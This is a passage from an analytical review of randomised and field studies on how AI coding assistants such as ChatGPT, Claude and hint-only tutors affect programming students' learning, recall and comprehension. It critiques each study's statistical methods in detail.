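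The randomised results are also hard to reconcile with a loss of 0.2 questions per solution request. Students who could paste sent an average of 4.9 such requests, and explanation requests would have offset almost none of the loss. If ChatGPT affected learning only through the requests students made, access should therefore have lowered the average score by about one question. The estimate in that experiment was a gain of one question, and its 95% interval extends only to a loss of 0.8. Either ChatGPT helped in some way not captured by the counts of requests, or much of the apparent harm from solution requests comes from differences between students who asked for more solutions and those who asked for fewer.

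Lehmann and colleagues also looked at which students benefited from explanations. Among the 38 students in the second experiment, each explanation request was associated with 0.62 more correct answers for those who had programmed before in any language (standard error 0.18), but only 0.19 more for complete beginners (standard error 0.28). Someone who has never programmed may not know enough to ask a useful question or follow the reply. But the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance, and the students with coding experience, who also tended to ask for more explanations, may have asked better questions.

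### Homework and ChatGPT outages

The Cologne paper also reports a field study of 113 graduate students in a course at a Dutch university, who answered up to 65 programming questions as homework. Lehmann and colleagues could not see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each submitted program resembled ChatGPT's own code, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.42. For each question, they added up the student's similarity scores on earlier questions to estimate how much she had relied on ChatGPT so far.

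Lehmann and colleagues first compared each student's grades with her own grades on other questions and with classmates' grades on the same question. Answers identical to ChatGPT's scored 0.18 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers with no resemblance to it. But each identical answer a student had given earlier in the course was associated with a grade 0.018 lower on the current question. They interpret this to mean that ChatGPT helps students with the current question but makes them do worse on later ones.

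This analysis removes differences between students that stay constant, such as talent, but not those that change during the course. A student who falls ill in the third week may start copying answers and get worse grades for the rest of the term, and the regression would count the lower grades as an effect of the copying.

To get round this problem, the researchers used ChatGPT's outages, in the following steps:

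1. ChatGPT sometimes stops working, and neither students nor teachers decide when. Fortune (2023) described a July outage in which reports of problems peaked at about 5,400 on a Tuesday morning, leaving at least one student stranded with a deadline.
2. A student who does her homework during an outage cannot copy from ChatGPT, so her code should resemble its code less. It did (p = .005), and students who had been through more outages also had lower running totals of similarity (p = .002).
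3. Outages therefore work something like a lottery, in which some students happen to rely on ChatGPT less than others on their earlier homework.
4. If these students get better grades on later questions, and outages affect later grades only by reducing copying, then copying must have lowered the grades of the others.
5. Dividing the difference in later grades by the difference in copying gives the effect of one copied answer. Nie and colleagues similarly divided the effect of offering a chatbot by the share of students who used it.

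Economists call a source of chance variation like this an instrument. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, explains why instruments are useful. People who choose to adopt an LLM may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't, but a sudden loss of access affects everyone at once, whatever their reasons for using it.

With outages as the instrument, each earlier answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered the current grade by 0.06 (standard error 0.02, p = .002), about three times as much as in the first analysis. The benefit to the current question disappeared. If the estimate is right, it is the paper's best evidence that copying solutions harms learning, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

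Outages work as an instrument only if they measurably change students' use of ChatGPT. If use barely changes, step 5 divides by a number close to zero, and a small chance difference in grades turns into a large estimated effect. Researchers measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic, and many treat anything above 10 as safe. With a single instrument, the F-statistic is the square of the ratio between the estimated effect of outages on use and its standard error. The p-values in step 2 imply an F-statistic of about 8 for the current question and 10 for the running total.

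*Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020) showed that the rule of 10 is too lenient. The usual significance test keeps false positives to 5 per cent only if the F-statistic is above 104.7. Researchers who keep the threshold at 10 need an estimate at least 3.43 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96. When Lee and colleagues applied such corrections to 57 papers in a leading economics journal, half of the significant results were no longer significant. The estimate of 0.06 is about 3.1 standard errors from zero, so it would also fail the stricter test.

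*One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) is less strict. It argues that the usual confidence intervals work well in most applied work with one instrument and one variable, because a weak instrument also produces a large standard error, which readers can take as a warning.

The Dutch study is harder to defend on these grounds because it has to separate the effects of two variables, the current answer and the running total, using two instruments. *One-Sample Mendelian Randomization and Instrumental Variable Analyses in R and Stata* (2026) gives an example from a different field in which two variables have ordinary F-statistics of 630 and 340, but these fall to 63 and 60 once the calculation allows for the instruments being related to both variables in similar ways. The Dutch study's F-statistics start at 8 and 10, so even a small fall would be a problem. The Anderson-Rubin test would be a better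 basis for judging the result because it remains valid however weak the instruments are.

The outages also varied widely in size. The researchers' outage measure averaged 882 per answer, with a standard deviation of 5,735 and a maximum of 58,500. A few large outages therefore account for most of the variation, so the result depends heavily on the students who happened to be working during them.

**Other effects of an outage.** Step 4 assumes that an outage affects later grades only by preventing students from copying code. But students choose when to work, and those who leave homework until a busy evening may experience more outages than those who start early. Adjusting for each student's usual performance removes this problem only if their habits stay the same throughout the course. Other websites might also fail during an outage. Researchers at Singapore Management University used ChatGPT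 outages to study stock trading and found that volume fell by about 10 per cent. They searched the news to make sure that no other services had failed at those times.

An outage also cuts off explanations. If explanations help students learn, losing them should lower later grades and hide part of the harm from copying, so the true harm of a copied answer would be larger than 0.06. The estimate still combines two effects that the rest of the paper tries to separate.

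Measuring ChatGPT use by how closely a student's code resembles ChatGPT's misses students who asked it to explain something and then wrote their own code, and those who rewrote its answer enough to disguise it. It also counts people who never used ChatGPT but wrote the obvious program, since short exercises often have only one or two sensible solutions. Lehmann and colleagues also adjusted for a plagiarism score, which averaged 0.71 out of 1, more likely because correct programs look alike than because nearly everyone was copying. Students who had learned good style from ChatGPT would also start to write code more like its own.

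The size of the estimate suggests that much of the similarity was ordinary resemblance. The average student's running total was 12.2. At 0.06 per point, that would have lowered the average grade by 0.73. The actual average was 0.95, so without ChatGPT it would have been 1.68, which is above the maximum of 1. Either most of the 12.2 points came from code that students would have written anyway, or the effect of 0.06 applies only to small changes in use.

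The average grade was 0.95 out of 1, so most answers must have received full or nearly full marks. Across the 6,594 answers analysed, students lost the equivalent of about 330 full answers, and the whole estimate depends on who lost those marks and when. The researchers also excluded 181 questions that students had not attempted, since there was no code to compare, and that number is large relative to 330. If an outage led some students to skip questions they would have got wrong, the remaining answers would look better than they should.

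The later questions were also homework, which students could do with ChatGPT open, so they are not an unassisted test. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades* reports a study of more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university, in which grades in courses heavy on writing and coding rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mainly for homework. Lehmann and colleagues tried to account for ChatGPT use on the later questions by adjusting for how much the current answer resembled ChatGPT's. But their outage-based estimate for the current answer is −0.35 with a standard error of 0.56, and its 95% interval, from about −1.4 to 0.7, is wider than the grading scale.

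## Tutors that hold back the answer, and lessons in how to ask

If copying finished solutions harms learners, as Lehmann and colleagues argue, a course could offer an assistant that refuses to write them, make students explain generated code before using it, or teach students to ask for explanations instead of solutions. Researchers have tried all three with people learning to program. These approaches usually changed how learners worked while they had the assistant, but there is much less evidence that they changed what learners could do without it. The largest difference comes from a trial in which one group had, in effect, rehearsed for the final task.

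### A tutor that will not write the solution

Iris is a chatbot built into Artemis, the online platform where students at the Technical University of Munich do programming exercises. Bassner, Frankford and Krusche (2024) introduced it in *Iris* as a virtual tutor that guides students through an exercise. Iris has access to the exercise, the student's code, her earlier attempts and the results of automatic tests on her program, so she doesn't have to paste in the exercise and her code as she would with ChatGPT.

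*An AI-driven virtual tutor for computer science education*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes software that filters out irrelevant questions, selects the relevant files from the student's work, drafts a reply, and checks it for leaked solutions before the student sees it. The help becomes more explicit in four steps: a hint about which lines to look at, a guiding question, an explanation of the general idea, and an example of a similar problem.

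The earliest evidence on Iris was a survey. The Iris team's *Study Results* page reports that 1,655 students were enrolled in three introductory courses, of whom 221 sent the tutor ten or more messages and 121 answered the survey. Half agreed that Iris had improved their understanding of programming concepts, and 92 per cent felt comfortable asking it questions without fear of judgement. The university takes the survey as a sign that Iris does not make students over-reliant, but 43 per cent said they would find it hard to solve the exercises without it.

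The team then randomly assigned 33 students to program an algorithm in Java with Iris, ChatGPT or no AI. The researchers found no significant differences in learning, speed or accuracy, but with about 11 students per group they could have detected only very large ones. In interviews, students said time pressure had led them to put finishing the task ahead of learning from it.

### The Munich trial

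The larger trial took place in an introductory programming course at the same university. Students had 90 minutes for a Java exercise on concurrency, in which they had to add up numbers by dividing the work among threads, parts of a program that run side by side. The researchers randomly gave students Iris, unrestricted ChatGPT, or no AI. The group without AI could still use ordinary web resources. Students took a knowledge test before and after the exercise, and the researchers also measured how well they understood code.

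The table gives averages for the 275 students in the analysis, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Iris | ChatGPT | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 91 | 88 | 96 |
| Exercise score (%) | 57.5 (37.4) | 71.8 (39.7) | 29.9 (36.2) |
| Frustration | 3.21 (1.18) | 3.13 (1.21) | 4.09 (1.00) |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.82 (0.70) | 2.64 (0.65) | 2.42 (0.74) |

On the exercise, students with ChatGPT scored 1.10 SD higher than students without AI, and students with Iris scored 0.76 SD higher. Iris users scored about 14 points lower than ChatGPT users (0.38 SD, p = .031), presumably because they had to write more of the program themselves.

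The Iris team add that ChatGPT pushed scores towards the top of the scale, while Iris preserved the differences between students who understood the material and those who did not. The standard deviations give this little support, since the ChatGPT group's is the largest of the three. With an average of 72 and an SD of 40, at least 19 per cent of that group must have scored below half marks, so even unrestricted access to ChatGPT did not guarantee a working program.

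All three groups did better on the knowledge test after the exercise than before it. They did not differ significantly in how much they improved (p = .311) or in how well they understood code (p = .136). Contractor and Reyes, who describe the test as supervised and unassisted, report that after adjusting for the pre-test, gains were 0.07 SD smaller with Iris and 0.01 SD smaller with ChatGPT than in the control group.

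With about 90 students per group, the 95% interval around each estimate extends roughly 0.29 SD on either side, or somewhat less if pre-test scores predict post-test scores well. The 90% interval for ChatGPT runs from about −0.25 to 0.23 SD. This is fairly good evidence against a gain or loss of 0.3 SD, but the data are consistent with a gain or loss of 0.10 SD, Kraft's median effect.

The same uncertainty applies to the comparison between Iris and ChatGPT, so we can't tell from this trial whether withholding solutions protects learning. There was also no detectable harm from ChatGPT for a safer tutor to prevent. ChatGPT did harm learning in the Turkish mathematics trial, where, according to Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students whose chatbot had safeguards avoided the loss.

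### Frustration, motivation and the "comfort trap"

Iris and ChatGPT both made the exercise much less frustrating, by 0.81 SD and 0.87 SD respectively, with no significant difference between them (p = .886). This is a benefit even without extra learning, because frustrated beginners may give up on programming. But the trial lasted only one session, which is too short to measure whether less frustrated students stay in the course longer.

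Only Iris significantly raised intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake. Students with Iris scored 0.55 SD higher than the control group (p < .001), and students with ChatGPT scored 0.32 SD higher (p = .076). But when the two tools were compared directly, Iris's advantage was 0.25 SD, which could easily be due to chance (p = .234). The data fit the idea that a hint-giving tutor motivates students more, but they fit about as well with the idea that both tools help equally.

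Students rated ChatGPT higher than Iris for ease of use (4.36 against 3.97), useful feedback (3.98 against 3.54) and helping them solve problems with the exercise (4.08 against 3.49). Ratings of general helpfulness did not differ significantly. Because ChatGPT users learned no more than Iris users, the researchers call this preference a "comfort trap".

That label overstates the results. The preference would be a trap if it led students to choose a tool that teaches them less, and the trial found no sign of that. The ChatGPT group learned about as much as the other two groups, although the Technical University of Munich writes in its summary of the trial that smooth progress with unrestricted AI hides "less learning". Students with ChatGPT also got further with the exercise, so they were right that it had helped them more. Their preference does suggest that a university offering a hint-giving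 tutor will have trouble persuading students to use it when they can easily use ChatGPT instead.

### The 177 students missing from the analysis

The researchers randomly assigned 452 students but analysed only 275, after removing the other 177 (39 per cent) with what they call quality filters. On their results page they give only the total removed, not how many students each group lost or why.

If each group started with about 151 students, 60 per cent of the Iris group, 58 per cent of the ChatGPT group and 64 per cent of the control group remained. These shares are similar, but the groups may still have lost different kinds of student.

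The timing of the filters matters a great deal. If the filters removed students for something they did before opening the assistant, such as rushing through the pre-test, the remaining groups would still be comparable, and the results would apply to the more careful students. If the filters removed students for what they did during or after the exercise, access to AI could have affected who stayed in, and the comparison would have the weakness that Montgomery and colleagues describe.

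The bias could go either way. Students without AI were much more frustrated, so more of the weaker ones may have given up, leaving a stronger control group that would make AI look worse. But a filter might also remove students who pasted in ChatGPT's answer after five minutes and hurried through the final test, which would make AI look better because these students learned least.

If the missing students would have learned 0.5 SD less with ChatGPT than without it, the effect on learning across all 452 students would be roughly −0.2 SD instead of −0.01. The exercise result is much less sensitive to the missing students, who would have needed to score 65 points lower with ChatGPT than without it to cancel its 42-point advantage. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI improves assisted performance, but its null result on learning is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest.

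### When withholding leaves learners stuck

A tutor that withholds solutions could also do worse than an ordinary chatbot, because a learner who cannot use its hints gets nothing from it. *AI Cosmos* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University, reports a trial in which this may have happened.

The participants were learning competitive programming, in which people write programs to solve puzzle-like problems and an automatic judge tests them. Most were first-year undergraduates, and they were new to particular algorithms rather than to programming. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three assistants that used the same model. The first was an ordinary chatbot. The second was told to act as a teacher and not give complete solutions. The third, AI Cosmos, followed the same rule but added AI characters with set roles and a workspace where learners could write, run and debug code.

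In each of two training sessions, learners worked through one problem with their assistant, tried a second with help only if they needed it, and solved a third alone. They had to get full marks on each problem before moving on. A week later they took a test with two new problems.

| | AI Cosmos | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Test score (of 100) | 68.0 | 61.5 | 49.8 |
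| Test problems mastered (of 2) | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Learners whose chatbot was instructed to teach scored 11.7 points lower than those with an ordinary chatbot, but the differences in scores were not significant (p = .20). Because the groups were small, the 95% interval for the 11.7-point gap is wide, from a loss of about one SD to a gain of 0.3 SD. The trial does not show that withholding solutions harms learners, but it also does not support the idea that telling a chatbot to teach is enough to help them.

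The Tsinghua team put more weight on mastery, a stricter measure. Two experts judged whether each program properly implemented the right algorithm, without knowing which assistant the learner had used. On this measure AI Cosmos did better than the chatbot told to teach (p = .024). Its advantage over the ordinary chatbot was less certain, with 68 per cent of programs that earned any marks reaching mastery, against 45 per cent for the ordinary chatbot (p = .12). The team ran many comparisons and did not correct the exploratory ones for multiple testing. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it could not establish whether any of the assistants helped or harmed learning compared with having none.

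Dropout is a bigger problem here than in Munich. Of the 140 students recruited, 100 took the pre-test and 54 finished. Some of the others already knew the material, but some may have left because they could not get full marks on the training problems. Full marks were probably easier to get with a chatbot willing to write the answer, so the groups may have lost different kinds of students. It is also unclear how strictly the test measured unaided skill. It resembled a contest, in which people normally work alone, but the researchers warn that submissions from learners who can rely on generated code may partly reflect the assistant's work.

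Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, tested a way to help learners who get stuck. They had 131 adults do three Python tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor answered any request, including requests to write the program. Another only asked questions. The third began with a question, gave more help each time the learner failed to make progress, and went back to light hints once she succeeded. After several failures, it made the decision she was stuck on and moved to the next decision.

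The adaptive tutor required learners to make about as many decisions for themselves as the question-only tutor did, and frustrated them less. It also gave away the full answer less often, in one session in sixteen. The question-only tutor did so in one in six, even though it was designed only to ask questions.

Hou and colleagues studied effort, frustration and what learners handed over to the tutor. None of their research questions concerned a later test, so their results are about behaviour. They also cite evidence that restrictions may not last outside a laboratory. In one study, half of 885 students turned off an AI tutor's safeguards when given a button to do so.

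### Making learners explain the code

A course can limit what learners may do with the assistant instead of limiting what the assistant writes. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested this with 78 people in the United States. "Epistemic debt" is the gap between how complex a program is and how well its owner understands it. The participants were 53 undergraduates in computing and related subjects and 25 recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They could write a loop in JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the library they had to use.

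Each of the three groups had 26 people. The first wrote code by hand with the official React documentation. The second had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their code editor and could add its code to their program by clicking a button. The third had the same assistant, but the button stayed locked until they explained the code in their own words. GPT-4o marked each explanation from 1 to 5, and people who scored below 3 got guiding questions and another attempt. On average, people encountered the lock 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts to open it.

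Participants had up to 90 minutes to build a web page where students choose courses. Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, inserted a bug into the program and gave everyone 30 minutes to repair it. The bug made the page show a course as added without waiting for the server to confirm it, so the course could disappear when the user refreshed the page.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanations |
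|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks passed while building | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Minutes spent building | 88 | 48 | 65 |
| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The repair rate was 46 percentage points lower with unrestricted AI than with hand-written code (95% interval 22 to 70), and 38 points lower than with compulsory explanations (14 to 63). The trial was large enough to detect these differences, but the eight-point gap between the hand-written and explanation groups is too uncertain to interpret (−18 to 33). So the trial does not show that explaining generated code is as good as writing it.

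The comparison between the two AI groups has an important weakness, because the people who had to explain their code practised the idea they later needed. Each time the lock appeared, they had to explain how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the page keeps about the user's choices. The bug was a faulty state update. In Sankaranarayanan's marking standard, the example of an answer that just passed was an explanation that the program waits for the database before updating the list of courses, and the bug removed that step. A bug in another part of the program might have produced a much smaller gap.

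The comparison with the group who wrote by hand has a different problem, because a bug is easier to find in a short program you wrote yourself than in a finished one that Claude wrote. Sankaranarayanan reports that this group ran out of time after meeting 42 per cent of the requirements, though it passed 65 per cent of the automatic checks. Both AI groups had working code for adding courses before the bug was inserted, but it is less clear what the hand-written programs contained.

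People with unrestricted AI also finished building 40 minutes earlier than those who wrote by hand, so they had less time to get to know the code. The explanation group spent 16 minutes longer than the unrestricted group, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have helped. Giving the unrestricted group 16 more minutes to read its code would test this.

Even if the result is right, it concerns how well people understand a program they have just made, which matters for maintaining software. It does not show how much React they learned, because nobody had to write a new program or return for a test a week later. Sankaranarayanan also calculates epistemic debt by subtracting the repair rate from the average building score, which gives 69.3 points for unrestricted AI. It is hard to say what this difference measures, because the repair rate is a share of people and the building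 score is an average mark.

Six people with unrestricted AI repaired the bug. They had asked it for an average of 4.2 explanations, compared with 0.4 for the 20 who failed. Sankaranarayanan concludes that treating AI as a consultant preserves skill. But people chose what to ask, as with the Cologne messages, so the six may have been better programmers from the start.

### Puzzles, predictions and step-by-step questions

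Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared seven ways to make learners think about generated code. In one, learners typed over the code line by line while reading what each part did. In others, they put shuffled lines in order, corrected errors the AI had planted, or answered questions about the code. In Trace-and-Predict, they worked out the value of each variable as the program ran. In Lead-and-Reveal, the AI asked what the next step should be and showed each line of code only after the learner replied.

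They first tested the techniques on 82 students from intermediate programming courses, against a baseline in which students received the code with an explanation. Students then did similar tasks without AI. If the eight groups were of equal size, each had about ten people, so the study was likely to detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeded about 1.25 standard deviations. The study was reasonable for choosing promising designs, but the groups were too small to rank them well.

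The researchers judged that Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict offered the best balance between learning and effort. They refined both and had 42 students try each of them and the baseline. With Lead-and-Reveal, students' estimates of what they could code without AI were closer to what they could do, and their mental effort did not increase. That is useful, since students in Cologne with ChatGPT seemed to overestimate how much they had learned, but judging their ability more accurately doesn't mean students have become better programmers.

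*CodeTailor* (2024) tests the shuffled-lines idea by itself. When a student asks for help, the tool gives her the solution as a puzzle instead of finished code. Students practised two Python questions on lists and two on dictionaries, which store values under names. They had puzzles for one topic and a different form of help for the other, then took a post-test that required the same elements of code. According to Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students learned more from the puzzles than from being given the generated code.

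Both studies compare ways of delivering AI-generated code, and neither comparison includes practising without AI. A technique that teaches more than plain generated code could still teach less than practising without AI.

### Teaching students how to ask

Most students can use an assistant their teachers do not control, so a lesson in using it well might have a wider effect than a special tutor. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, tested four such lessons in a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga in autumn 2025. They randomly assigned all 1,024 enrolled students to the lessons, which took place in week 8, and analysed the 431 who completed every stage.

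The shortest lesson was a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor and not as a shortcut. In the second, students read comics in which a character got stuck on a programming problem and wrote a good request for help. In the third, they built such requests by choosing from options. In the fourth, they also wrote each part themselves and received automatic feedback.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked students to write a request to an AI that would help an imaginary classmate learn. They gave marks for six features, such as stating the learner's level, describing the difficulty and telling the AI not to reveal the solution. Before the lesson, students scored about 24 per cent on average.

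| Lesson | Median time (minutes) | Gain that day (points) | Gain six weeks later (points) | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Reading examples | 3 | 39 | 15 | 70.8% |
| Choosing parts | 11 | 45 | 17 | 69.1% |
| Choosing and writing | 37 | 51 | 24 | 71.0% |

Students who did the longer lessons wrote much better requests, and some of the advantage lasted until the end of the course. The groups' marks did not differ significantly (p = .339) on the final exam, which students took on paper, supervised and without assistance.

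Xiao and colleagues checked how large a difference between lessons the exam results could have missed. The 90% intervals for the difference between each pair of lessons stayed within 7.6 percentage points, but most did not rule out a difference of five points. Students who did one of the three longer lessons averaged about three points (0.18 SD) more than those who read only the reminder. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about −0.7 to 7 points, which suggests a benefit but does not establish one.

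Every group received some instruction, so the trial also cannot show how the lessons compare with no lesson. The small gain after the reminder may partly come from practice with the test or from several weeks of using AI in other courses.

The marking scheme gave credit for the six features that the lessons taught, and it measured whether students could write a good request when asked. The trial did not record what they typed into ChatGPT at home. Students in every group reported using AI for learning more than once a week, and those who had read only the reminder reported using it more than those who had done the 11-minute lesson. If students used their new skill on the test but kept asking for answers at home, the lessons would be unlikely to affect their exam results. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may also depend on what students do after the AI replies, which they did not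 measure, and want future trials to collect chat logs.

The researchers could also have included more students' exam marks. The last request-writing task was an optional extra question at the end of the exam, so the 431 students in the analysis were those who had the time and inclination to try it. Another 103 had finished the earlier stages, and including the marks of those who sat the exam would have enlarged the sample and avoided selecting students by what they did during the exam. If the true difference is about three points, detecting it would take roughly 500 students in each of two groups. The course had 1,024 students, which would have been just enough if the researchers had compared two lessons instead of four and kept nearly everyone.

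## Two 2026 experiments that found weaker comprehension and recall

Most of the trials so far found that an assistant improved people's work while they used it but made no detectable difference once it was gone. Two small experiments from 2026 found weaker comprehension or recall. Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI help understood it less well afterwards than those without. Researchers at the University of New South Wales had first-year students write short functions, and those who used ChatGPT remembered less about their code than those who searched the web.

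### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and Tamkin works there. The experiment used GPT-4o, an assistant from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The participants were new to the Trio library but not to programming, although Anthropic's summary post, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), calls them mostly junior.

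After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The other was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Participants got starter code and a brief explanation of the Trio concepts they needed, and could search the web. Half also had a chat window with an assistant that could see their code and would write a complete solution to either task on request. The instructions were to work as fast as possible.

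Immediately afterwards, participants took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on seven Trio concepts. Participants had to find errors in code, work out when each job in a program would start and finish, and explain principles, such as what happens to a parent job when one of its child jobs fails. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because they did not want to penalise syntax errors that anyone could fix with a web search. They registered the marking scheme before running the experiment.

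The AI group averaged about 50 per cent and the control group about 65. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points (0.74 SD, p = .010), though the paper gives it as 17 per cent. The control group's average is also reported inconsistently, as 67 per cent in the text of the post and about 65 in Anthropic's chart. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 27 percentage points, or 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the true loss could be modest or very large.

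The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. With 26 people per group, a gap has to reach about 0.56 SD to be statistically significant, so a smaller true loss would reach significance only if chance exaggerated it. Shen and Tamkin's estimate had already shrunk from a loss of 1.7 SD in their last pilot, which had 20 people, to less than half that in the main study.

By chance, the AI group finished the warm-up faster than the control group (6.5 minutes against 8), but fewer of its members got full marks on a short preliminary quiz about this kind of programming (three against six). Adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the result (0.73 SD). sicpers.info's critical review of the paper, *Opinionated Read*, points out that the counts in the table describing the participants don't add up. The percentages beside them do, so the most likely explanation is a couple of typing errors.

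Unusually for these trials, the assistant did not clearly help people with the task itself. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25 (p = .391), though four people in the control group failed to finish the second task and everyone with AI finished both. The time difference was small partly because nine participants retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and they took about as long as people without AI. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a reply to the paper, the software engineer Sean Goedecke estimates that the other AI users were about 25 per cent faster than the control group. Participants who retyped the code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

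The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned from its mistakes. The median participant ran into three errors during the tasks in the group without AI and only one in the group with it, and many of the control group's errors came from misusing Trio in ways that the quiz asked about. Their explanation is plausible, but they had not preregistered the comparison by question type, and each type had only a handful of questions.

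*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a blog post, objects that the control group worked against the clock in a bare browser editor without the code completion that developers normally have, so the experiment compared tools with no tools. The pilots support part of this. In the last one, only 60 per cent of the control group finished in time, because many struggled with Python punctuation that had nothing to do with Trio, and Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the instructions. The objection casts doubt on the completion times, but it is less clear why poor tools would raise the control group's quiz scores, unless struggling in a bare editor taught them more than working in a normal one would have.

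### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI into six patterns of use.

| What participants did with the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
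| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent, and the other twelve averaged 69 per cent, slightly above the control group. Shen and Tamkin write that the three high-scoring patterns "preserve learning outcomes". But participants chose their own patterns, just as the Cologne students chose what to ask, and Anthropic acknowledges in its post that the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the difference in scores.

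Comparing the high scorers with the whole control group also makes them look better than it should, because the control group includes people who would have handed everything over to the assistant if they could. In the extreme case, the twelve high scorers would be the strongest half of their group. The strongest half of the control group would have averaged about 82 per cent, so a score of 69 would be a loss of 13 points. The true loss is probably between zero and 13 points.

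The four people who changed their approach halfway provide slightly stronger evidence. They asked the assistant questions during the first task and had it write the code for the second. They scored badly on the quiz, mostly because they had mastered none of the second task's concepts. Differences in talent do not easily explain that, since the same people did both tasks. But they may have had the assistant write the second task's code because they found that task harder, in which case they would have learned less from it anyway.

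Asking for explanations was not enough by itself to protect learning. Of the 25 people with AI whose recordings survived, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and explanations were the most common kind of request, yet the AI group as a whole still fell far behind.

### Students recalling code they had submitted

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) studied people much closer to the usual idea of a novice, 59 computer science undergraduates who were taking or had recently finished their first programming course. The researchers randomly split them into two groups with a similar balance of men and women. Each student had 30 minutes to complete three short functions in C, an older language that many universities teach first. One group had ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, in a window beside the editor, and the other had Google with its AI features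 switched off.

Automatic tests marked the functions. The students then answered ten open questions without seeing their code, and answered the same questions online 48 hours later. Some questions were about general programming concepts and others about details of the student's own solutions. Three markers, who did not know which group a student was in, gave each answer between zero and two points.

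| | ChatGPT | Google without AI | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 26 | |
| Score on the three functions | 89% | 69% | 1.24 |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% | −0.71 |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% | −0.77 |
| Share of the code felt to be one's own | 45% | 81% | −1.05 |
| Minutes spent on the functions | 16.4 | 24.1 | |

All four differences in scores and ownership remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The size of the recall loss is very uncertain, as it was for the developers. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 3 to 21 percentage points on the day and from 4 to 22 two days later.

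Bergh and colleagues did not test what students knew beforehand. They asked students how long they had been programming, and the answers did not predict recall, but a question about general concepts still partly measures prior knowledge. With fewer than 30 students in each group, one group could easily have started a few points ahead.

The researchers excluded four students after assigning them, one who never opened ChatGPT and three who did not attempt the last function. One of the three had asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and reply only with questions and hints. The conversation repeated itself without progress until the time was nearly up, much as some learners got stuck with the hint-giving tutors. Excluding these students could hardly have produced a 12-point gap unless their scores were extreme.

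The gap did not change between the two quizzes, and Bergh and colleagues conclude that the groups forgot at the same rate. Both groups' averages fell by only one or two points, likely in part because the quizzes had the same questions. Recalling something strengthens the memory of it, as the researchers note in their review of earlier work, so taking the first quiz would have helped students on the second. Students also took the second quiz online, where they could easily have looked things up. The 48-hour result is better evidence that the first gap was not a momentary fluke than that using ChatGPT did lasting harm to students' learning.

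Students without AI reported that the work took much more effort as the functions got harder. Those with ChatGPT also rated the later functions as harder, but their reported effort rose only about half as much. The researchers tried to confirm this with an eye tracker and a heart-rate sensor, and found no significant differences. The heart-rate data were usable for only about a third of the tasks, so they are inconclusive.

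### What recall, comprehension and ownership measure

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning, which means gaining a skill that carries over to other programs, from understanding, which it uses to mean being able to reason about and work with one's own code. A person can become a better programmer by writing a program and later forget that program. The Sydney quiz tested both outcomes together.

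One question asked students to write down a line of code they had submitted. On the day, 85 per cent of the students without AI did so accurately, against 48 per cent of those with ChatGPT. This is unsurprising, because 15 of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group had pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted what came back. People remember the wording of text they copied less well than text they wrote, so this gap alone is weak evidence of what either group knew.

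The published counts show that this question, worth a tenth of the marks, accounts for about a quarter of the gap. The difference on the other nine questions is still about ten percentage points. Some of those were also about details of the student's solutions, and Bergh and colleagues do not report the general questions separately. A loss of general knowledge could therefore account for anything from none to most of the gap.

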